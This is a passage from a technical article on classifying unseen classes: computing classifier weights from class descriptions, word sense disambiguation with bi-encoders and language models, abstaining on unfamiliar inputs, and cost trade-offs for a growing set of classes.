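P z_u = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + … + c_S w_S, with c = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀ z_u

where S is the number of seen classes. The new weight vector is always a mixture of the seen classes' weight vectors, in amounts that depend on how the descriptions resemble each other. *CAST* can therefore treat a new class as partly like one seen class and partly like another. But it can't make use of a visual feature that none of the seen classes' weights respond to.

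### A worked example

Suppose the seen classes are horse and tiger, with these vectors:

| Class | Text vector | Trained weight vector |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Tiger | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2) |

With λ = 1, the matrix ZZᵀ + I has 2, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of WZᵀ are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Multiplying WZᵀ by the inverse of ZZᵀ + I halves its first two columns, so the rows of P are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying a text vector by P keeps its first two numbers and drops the third.

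The unseen class zebra has the text vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Its computed weight vector is (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.4 times the horse's weights plus 0.3 times the tiger's. If a picture of a zebra also has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the computed weights point in exactly the right direction, but the scores are 1.6 for horse, 1.2 for tiger and 1.0 for zebra, so the classifier predicts "horse".

The answer is wrong because the trained weight vectors have length 2 and the computed one has length 1. If we rescale all three to length 1, the scores become 0.8 for horse, 0.6 for tiger and 1.0 for zebra, which gives the right answer. A picture of a horse at (1, 0) still gets its highest score from the horse class.

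### Why computed weights lose to trained ones

The same problem of scale occurs in real classifiers. Cross-entropy training can keep lengthening the weight vectors of seen classes as long as this makes correct answers more probable, while regression with few pairs tends to produce shorter vectors. The first version of ICIS minimised the squared difference between computed and trained weights. Its accuracy on unseen bird species was 41.4% when the candidates were only unseen species, but 0.0% when they also included seen species.

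Christensen and colleagues then replaced the squared difference with 1 minus the cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Accuracy on unseen birds, with all species allowed as answers, rose from 0.0% to 36.6%, while accuracy on seen birds fell from 87.6% to 76.6%. The full method reached 45.8% on unseen birds and 73.7% on seen birds.

But this loss doesn't constrain the length of the new vectors, so the classifier can end up favoring unseen classes too much. On the scenes, accuracy on unseen classes rose from 0.0% to 45.2%, but accuracy on seen classes fell by about half, from 50.1% to 25.6%. Subtracting a constant from one group's scores, as described earlier, could adjust the balance without retraining.

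*CAST* handles scale with separate softmaxes, which fail when only one class is added. Softmax over a single class always gives it a probability of 100%, so practically every image would go to the new class. Rescaling the weight vectors or subtracting a constant avoids this. The gloss bi-encoder doesn't have the scale problem, because the same encoder produces the vectors for seen and unseen senses.

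Even at the right length, a computed vector is only an estimate. Training adapts the weights for a horse to whatever separates horses from the other seen animals. A mixture of the horse's and the tiger's weights reflects what a zebra has in common with both, but it was never trained to tell zebras from either. The table shows the accuracy Heyden and colleagues report when all classes were possible answers.

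| Collection | ICIS, seen | ICIS, unseen | ICIS, harmonic mean | *CAST*, seen | *CAST*, unseen | *CAST*, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 93.3% | 35.6% | 51.6% | 89.6% | 46.2% | 60.9% |
| Birds | 73.7% | 45.8% | 56.5% | 85.2% | 32.4% | 46.9% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 87.9% | 7.6% | 14.1% | 77.9% | 18.2% | 29.6% |
| Flowers | 97.6% | 23.4% | 37.8% | 85.4% | 51.3% | 64.1% |

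*CAST* has a higher harmonic mean than ICIS on three of the four collections, although it needs no iterative training. Heyden and colleagues think it does worse on birds because a linear map misses the fine differences between species. The type of description may also contribute. The ICIS figures for animals and birds match those Christensen and colleagues obtained with attributes, while *CAST* used text vectors. The bird attributes specify colours, patterns and shapes, which a text vector may represent only vaguely.

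Heyden and colleagues also estimated how many labelled images it takes to match a description. They compared *CAST* with class weights made by averaging image vectors, with only the ten unseen animals as possible answers. *CAST* was right about 70% of the time, roughly the same as averages of two images per class. For giraffes, rats and walruses, it did at least as well as weights made from all the available images, but for bats and blue whales it did worse.

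### Classes unlike any seen one

Suppose we add blue whale to the small example, with the text vector (0.28, 0, 0.96). Its largest entry is the third, where horse and tiger both have a zero. The matrix P drops that entry, so the computed weights are (0.28, 0). These point in the same direction as the horse's weights, so after rescaling the two classes have the same weights and the classifier can't distinguish them.

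Heyden and colleagues measure this problem with the semantic extrapolation residual, which is the length of the part of a text vector that no combination of the seen classes' text vectors can reproduce. For text vectors of length 1, it lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.96. Among their ten unseen animals, the blue whale had the largest residual, and its computed weights were the furthest from those of a classifier trained on pictures of it. The average residual was also higher for collections on which *CAST* was less accurate, though four collections are not much evidence.

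The residual is easy to compute before adding a class, and a high value is a useful warning. A low value is less reassuring, because with 1,000 seen classes and text vectors of 512 numbers, the seen vectors can usually be combined to reproduce any vector exactly, so the residual is zero even for a very unusual class.

A larger set of seen classes helps if it includes classes similar to the unseen ones. Christensen and colleagues fitted ICIS to a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using CLIP's text vectors as descriptions. It got 86.1% of the unseen animals right, but only 27.8% of the unseen birds. The version that used attributes and a classifier trained on other birds got 60.6% of the unseen birds right.

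### Names and definitions that don't help

A class's name may contain little information about what its members look like. Christensen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with word vectors from Wikipedia, which reflect how people use the names in text. The table shows accuracy on unseen classes when only those classes are possible answers.

| Description | Birds | Animals | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
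| Word vectors from Wikipedia | 6.0% | 65.2% | 19.7% |
| CLIP text vectors | 27.8% | 86.1% | 38.1% |
| Random guessing | 2.0% | 10.0% | 1.4% |

CLIP's text encoder was trained on captions together with their pictures, so its vectors carry more information about appearance. Names can also mislead, since averaging the vectors for "guinea" and "pig" gives a result closer to a farm animal than to a rodent. Wording affects accuracy even with CLIP. When Heyden and colleagues tried eight ways of describing the unseen animals, from the bare name to a list of features, accuracy varied by up to about 8 points.

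Descriptions that are accurate but nearly identical cause a different kind of error. ICIS recognised only 5% of the tree sparrow pictures, its worst result for any unseen bird. It mistook most of the others for other sparrows, including two seen classes, the house sparrow and the chipping sparrow. The computed weights captured what a sparrow looks like but not the small details that distinguish this species.

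Glosses have the same weakness. WordNet defines one sense of "restrict" as "place restrictions on" and another as "place limits on". A gloss encoder tends to give these definitions similar vectors, so the sentence containing "restrict" has little influence on which sense scores higher.

A gloss can also be too narrow. Philippov and colleagues discuss a sentence expressing the wish that political leaders were "mute". The only sense listed for the adjective is medical and describes people who cannot speak because of hereditary deafness. All three lexicographers who reviewed the item declined to choose that sense. A better encoder wouldn't help here, but adding a gloss for the missing sense could.

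### Glite LENS and better training labels

The 2020 bi-encoder's design is still competitive. Philippov and colleagues rebuilt it with newer parts as Glite LENS. Each of its two encoders is a copy of ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT, with 149 million weights. The sentence encoder also reads the five sentences before the target sentence and the one after it. The gloss encoder reads the word, its part of speech, synonyms and example sentences along with the definition. Training also uses the glosses of other words in the same batch as wrong answers.

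This is the bi-encoder that scored 83.6 on the WSD Evaluation Framework. Its F1 score is 87.4 on a version of the framework that has corrected labels and leaves out words with only one sense. Philippov and colleagues know of no bi-encoder with a higher published score. To find out where the improvement came from, they trained the old and the new bi-encoder on both SemCor's original labels and new labels from the language model GPT-5.5.

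| Bi-encoder | SemCor labels | Standard benchmark | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 design | Original | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2020 design | New | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Glite LENS | Original | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Glite LENS | New | 83.6 | 87.4 |

The 77.7 is from their own training run and is slightly below the published 79.0. On the standard benchmark, new labels and newer parts each added about 3 points, and together they added 6.

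The longer descriptions contributed little. Removing the synonyms and examples from the full system made almost no difference, and adding them to the old design without the other changes made it worse. The choice of input vector mattered much more. When the sentence encoder used a vector for the whole text instead of the target word's vector, accuracy on the paper's own test set fell from 90.6% to 81.7%.

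Reading sentences and glosses together is no longer clearly more accurate than encoding them separately. ConSeC, a 2021 system that reads them together, scored 84.1 on the standard benchmark after training on the same new labels, but its 0.4-point lead over Glite LENS could easily be due to chance. Because Glite LENS can store its gloss vectors, it labels a million words for about 13 cents. The most accurate language model in the paper gets 95.6% right on the paper's test set, compared with 90.5% for Glite LENS, but costs about $10,700 per million words.

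The new labels cover all 226,036 examples in SemCor and cost $866. GPT-5.5 labeled each word given its context and possible senses, and its labels differed from the originals for 21.3% of all examples and 29.9% of verbs. Not every difference is an error in SemCor, but the higher scores after retraining suggest that most of the changes were improvements. Labels from Gemma 4 31B, an open model, cost $155 and led to similar gains.

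With the GPT-5.5 labels, the 2020 bi-encoder and two other older systems improved only on items whose correct sense is not the one WordNet lists first. They gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on these items and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on items where the first sense is correct. The original labels seem to have favoured the first sense too often, since it accounts for 73.7% of them and 68.1% of the GPT-5.5 labels.

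These are not scores on unseen senses, which Philippov and colleagues don't report separately. A sense that WordNet lists second or third may have hundreds of training examples. The new labels also cover more senses than the old ones, so some previously unseen senses now have examples. Measuring the effect on unseen senses would require recounting the examples under the new labels and scoring only the items whose correct sense still has none.

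## What to do when new classes will keep arriving

A classifier whose weights are computed from class descriptions can add a new class as soon as someone describes it. But some descriptions are poor, and when the set of classes keeps growing, some classes appear in the data before anyone has listed them. The remaining options are to label a few examples, let the classifier abstain, group the inputs it abstains on into new classes, or have a large language model choose the class.

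### Adding a class from a few labelled examples

The simplest case is a classifier that already uses a centroid for every class. A new class gets the average of its examples' vectors, and each further example h changes this average as follows:

centroid ← centroid + (h − centroid) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of examples so far. The other centroids stay the same, although the new class can still win some of their inputs.

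Adding a centroid to a trained probe is riskier. Suppose every input vector starts with the same large number, like the rogue dimensions in BERT. Inputs from class A lie at (10, 1, 0) and inputs from class B at (10, 0, 1), and the probe has learned the weights (0, 2, −2) for A and (0, −2, 2) for B. It ignores the first number because that number doesn't help separate A from B. We now add class C, whose examples lie at (10, 1, 1), and use their centroid as its weight vector. An input from A scores 2 for A and 101 for C, so the probe labels it C. It also labels every input from B as C.

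Subtracting the average of the old training vectors, (10, 0.5, 0.5), turns the new weight vector into (0, 0.5, 0.5). An A input then scores 2 for A and 0.5 for C, while a C input scores 1 for C and 0 for the other two. The new vector's length still matters, because if it were more than four times as long, C would outscore A on A's own inputs. Anyone adding a vector this way should therefore check it on held-out examples of the old classes.

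Retraining the whole linear layer avoids the problem of scale, and it takes little compute because the encoder is frozen and its vectors can be reused. At four bytes per number, the BERT vectors for all 226,036 examples in SemCor take up about 0.7 gigabytes, so one can store them and retrain whenever a class arrives. The retraining has to include the old examples. If the probe trains only on examples of the new class, each update pulls that class's weight vector toward those examples and pushes the other classes' vectors away, and the probe soon starts to predict the new class for everything.

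Finding the examples is usually more work. For word senses, the dictionary may already contain some. *Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish* (Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of the senses in WordNet have example sentences, as do all senses in Svensk ordbok, a Swedish dictionary that averages 3.4 per sense. The CoarseWSD-20 results showed that one to three sentences can be enough when the senses are easy to tell apart.

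### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also reject an input that doesn't resemble any seen class. The usual rule is to reject the input if its highest similarity to any seen class is below a threshold. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.9 rejected an input halfway between two seen classes, because its similarity to each was only 0.71. But the classifier can still accept an input from an unseen class that lies closer to a seen one. An input at (0.95, 0.31) has a similarity of 0.95 to the example of A at (1, 0), so the classifier would label it A. A threshold of 0.97 would reject that input, but it would also reject more inputs that belong to A.

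Softmax probability is a poor substitute for similarity here because it only compares the classes with one another. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the first gets a probability of 73%. Multiplying the input by five also multiplies both scores by five, ignoring biases, and raises that probability to 99.3%, even if the input is now unlike anything in the training data. If a word has only one seen sense, a softmax over its seen senses always gives that sense 100%, so the classifier would never reject an input.

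Dictionary makers need a similar rule to find word uses that their dictionary doesn't cover. Katrin Erk defined this task in 2006 as unknown sense detection. It requires only a yes or no answer, not the closest listed sense. Erk's method flags a use if every listed sense is closer to some other listed sense than to that use, so it has no fixed threshold.

*Detection of non-recorded word senses* (Lautenschlager, 2023) tested the threshold rule on English and Swedish text, using WordNet and Svensk ordbok. The system makes a vector for each sense from its gloss or its example sentences. It compares these vectors with the vector of the word in a new sentence, using XL-LEXEME, an encoder trained to judge whether two uses of a word have the same meaning.

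To choose the settings, Lautenschlager hid some of the senses and checked whether the system flagged uses of them. In one round on English, with a threshold of about 0.48, 69% of the flagged uses were uncovered, but the system found only 38% of all uncovered uses. Vectors made from example sentences worked much better than those made from glosses for WordNet, but glosses worked better for the Swedish dictionary, so both are worth trying.

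Lautenschlager then ran the system on large samples of news and nineteenth-century text (the older Swedish text starts in 1790). Native speakers judged the uses furthest from every listed sense. The table compares these uses with random samples.

| Language | Uncovered uses in a random sample | Uncovered uses among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45 of 473 (9.5%) | 45 of 322 (14.0%) |
| Swedish | 95 of 674 (14.1%) | 600 of 927 (64.7%) |

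In Swedish, the system made the search for missing senses far more efficient. In English, six out of seven flags were false alarms, and the small gain over random sampling could be due to chance. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the annotators of the flagged English uses could choose from more WordNet senses, which left fewer uses uncovered. Annotators also often disagreed, with agreement of 0.38 for English and 0.56 for Swedish on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

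The drop from 69% to 14% in English is partly due to uncovered uses being less common. Hiding senses had raised their share to probably about 30% of the items, judging by the score of a baseline that guessed at random. If only 9.5% of uses are uncovered, a system with the same recall and false alarm rate is right in only about 35% of its flags. The rest of the drop may have occurred because real gaps in a dictionary are harder to notice than deliberately hidden senses. A threshold that looks good on held-out classes can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use, so it needs checking on a random sample of real inputs.

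A threshold also can't separate a listed class that has no examples from a class that nobody has listed. Lautenschlager and colleagues note that their system flags uses of a sense that is in the dictionary if its entry lacks information the system needs, such as an example sentence. A probe with a threshold would likewise reject inputs from its unseen classes, inputs from classes missing from the inventory, and unusual inputs from seen classes, so someone still has to sort the rejected inputs.

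### Grouping the refused inputs

Word sense induction could do some of this sorting. It groups a word's uses without a list of senses, usually by clustering their vectors. But it works poorly on ordinary text, as *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) shows with nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor.

The paper scores groupings with F-B³. For each use of a word, precision is the share of uses in its group that have the same sense, and recall is the share of all uses with that sense that are in its group. Both are averaged over all uses, and F-B³ is the harmonic mean of the two averages. The baseline puts all uses of a word into one group.

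| Method | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| One group per word | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| PolyLM, the best earlier system | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| Clustered BERT vectors, with extra unlabelled sentences | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Clustered BERT vectors, with Wiktionary | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o, asked to group the sentences | 66.9 | not given |

On the test set, the only method that beats the baseline of doing nothing is one that already has a list of senses, from Wiktionary. It uses the dictionary to fine-tune BERT, to set the number of groups, and to supply example sentences that must be grouped together if they illustrate the same sense.

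The baseline is hard to beat because most words are used in one sense most of the time. Suppose nine of a word's ten uses have an old sense and one has a new sense. Putting all ten in one group, as the baseline does, scores 90 but doesn't reveal the new sense. Splitting the old uses into groups of five and four, and adding the new use to the group of four, lowers the score to 67. F-B³ is therefore a poor measure of whether a method finds rare senses, and a two-point lead over the baseline is weak evidence that the method finds them.

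Earlier tests made induction look more successful because they concentrated on words with many senses. On a 2013 test, PolyLM scored 66.7 and the baseline 61.2. Llama models also tended to stop following the task after about 300 sentences, and all the language models sometimes refused or asked for a list of senses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

Refused inputs are a somewhat different problem, because the threshold has already removed many uses of known senses. But they include false alarms, and even a group without errors has no name. Matching the group to a description can solve the naming problem. *TartuNLP @ AXOLOTL-24* (2024) takes uses that a classifier has flagged as new and matches them with definitions from the Finnish, Russian and German editions of Wiktionary. *Presence or Absence* (Ma, Schlechtweg and Zhao, 2024) clusters word uses to find those that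 match no dictionary entry, then has GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 write definitions for them. Once a person has checked a group's definition, the classifier can treat the group like any other described class.

### Asking a language model to choose

If the classes have definitions, a large language model can choose among them without training on the task. Philippov and colleagues measured how well this works in SenseBench, the test of 57 models mentioned earlier. Each model gets a sentence with some surrounding text and a numbered list of the target word's WordNet senses, with definitions, synonyms and examples, and returns the number of the sense it chooses. The table shows results on their 4,861 items with corrected labels. The coarse score treats similar senses as one.

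| Model | Accuracy | Coarse accuracy | Cost per million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% | $10,700 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% | $14,555 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% | $7,227 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 93.4% | not given | $368 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 92.4% | not given | $35.40 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0% | not given | $5.80 |

The differences among the top three are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 of the items, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered those. Among the cheap models, Phi 4 Mini is barely better than always choosing the most frequent sense, which scores 61.6%. Gemma without reasoning scores within about three points of GPT-5.5 at a three-hundredth of the price.

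The models do much worse on some items. Three lexicographers reviewed 307 items whose labels were in doubt, and on these the top three models scored between 65% and 68%, or about 87% when senses were merged.

This approach avoids the probe's failure because the model has no separate weight vector for each sense. It compares the sentence with the definitions in the prompt, so adding a sense means adding a line of text. On *FEWS*, Qwen-3-4B, a small model that Sumanathilaka and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 76.5 on the few-shot split and 72.7 on the zero-shot split. That is a drop of about 4 points, while the probe dropped 72. GlossGPT, an earlier system from the same group, scored 90.7 and 79.5. Fine-tuning a small language model is not clearly better than older ways of using glosses, since ESR, a system from 2021, scored 83.4 and 75.8 in the same comparison.

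Large language models have improved quickly. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82.3 on an earlier version of the SenseBench items, or 83.2 with three worked examples in the prompt. Those scores were about level with the best specialised systems and well below a human expert on a sample of the items. With nearly the same items and labels, GPT-5.5 scores 91.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92.1. The newer models also depend less on the form of the prompt. In the 2025 paper, shuffling the definitions lowered the average score, especially for the smallest model. When Philippov and colleagues shuffled them for five strong models, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average.

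### Classes that are new to the language model

These scores don't show how a language model would handle a class that was absent from its pretraining data. WordNet's definitions have been public for decades, and the models were probably trained on many sentences that use each sense. For a product category invented today, the model would have only the definition it is given.

Memorised answers can't explain the results. Philippov and colleagues changed 211 labels, which turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. A model that repeated the published labels would have lost accuracy. Meconi and colleagues had people label 1,000 sentences that were not in any public test, and GPT-4o scored 84.3 on them. But both tests use WordNet's existing senses, so neither shows how the models handle new classes. The test suggested earlier would show this, because it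 uses classes newer than the model's training data.

SenseBench also doesn't test whether a model can detect that the right answer is missing, because every model has to choose one of the listed senses. The lexicographers could decline to answer, and at least one declined on 77 of the 363 items they reviewed. In one of these items, "input" refers to a field on a computer screen, but WordNet lists only a component of production and a signal entering an electronic system. Philippov and colleagues removed 27 items because at least two lexicographers could not answer. Before relying on a language model for a growing inventory, one should add the option "none of these", delete the correct definition from some test items, and count how often the model picks that option.

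A word has only a few senses, but a document classifier may have thousands of classes, and putting all their definitions into every prompt takes a lot of compute. A method that needs less compute can make a shortlist first. *Inspicio* (Ciletti, 2026) has a language model write up to three definitions of a Latin or Ancient Greek verb as used in a sentence, then finds the WordNet entries closest to them. With the best combination of models, the correct entry was among the first 50 for 96% of 150 test items. The final choice can be right only when the shortlist contains the correct entry, so accuracy with these shortlists could be at most 96%.

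### A worked choice for 1,000 classes

Suppose a company sorts incoming documents into 1,000 classes. It has labelled examples for only 800 of them, and the other 200 make up 2% of the documents. An ordinary probe would misclassify all of that 2%.

The company should first find out whether the 200 classes have definitions. If not, writing them is probably the best use of the first few days. At five minutes each, 200 definitions take about 17 hours. Finding examples by labelling random documents would take much longer, because the average unseen class accounts for one document in 10,000, and finding five examples of it would take about 50,000 labels. If the company labels only refused documents, and 20% of these belong to unseen classes, it still needs about 5,000 labels. Asking the people who created the classes for one or two typical documents of each class would be much quicker.

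When definitions are available, the choice depends mainly on volume. The next table shows costs at two volumes, based on SenseBench prices, including the price of the bi-encoder Glite LENS.

| Method | 10,000 inputs | 100 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Glite LENS | under 1 cent | $13 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | $0.35 | $3,540 |
| GPT-5.5 | $107 | $1.07 million |

These prices are for single words with short lists of senses. Documents would cost more, but the price ratios are still a useful guide. For 10,000 documents, the company can use the best language model instead of building a classifier. It should still shortlist perhaps 20 classes per document, and use held-out classes to check how often the shortlist includes the right class.

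For 100 million documents, computing class weights from the definitions is the better starting point. After correcting for seen-class bias, the company could send the 2% of documents with the least certain answers to GPT-5.5, for about $21,400 at the same prices. Without that correction, the classifier would confidently mislabel many documents from unseen classes, and they would never reach the language model. As labelled examples come in, the company can retrain the classifier on them and move their classes out of the zero-shot split.

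If the company can get neither definitions nor examples for some classes, no method can assign documents to them better than guessing. The company should set the classifier to leave uncertain documents unlabeled and have people sort them, which will also produce the first examples of the new classes.

How often to refuse depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer costs E and a human review costs R, answering automatically is cheaper only when

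probability that the answer is correct > 1 − R/E

If a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $4, the classifier should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $50, the threshold rises to 96%. A probe's own probability is too optimistic because it barely accounts for unseen classes. Suppose the probe gives its top class 97%, and is right 97% of the time on such documents when they belong to seen classes. If 5% of the documents with scores like this belong to unseen classes, the probe is right on 0.95 × 97%, or about 92%, of them. That is below the 96% threshold, so a person should check these documents when a mistake costs $50.
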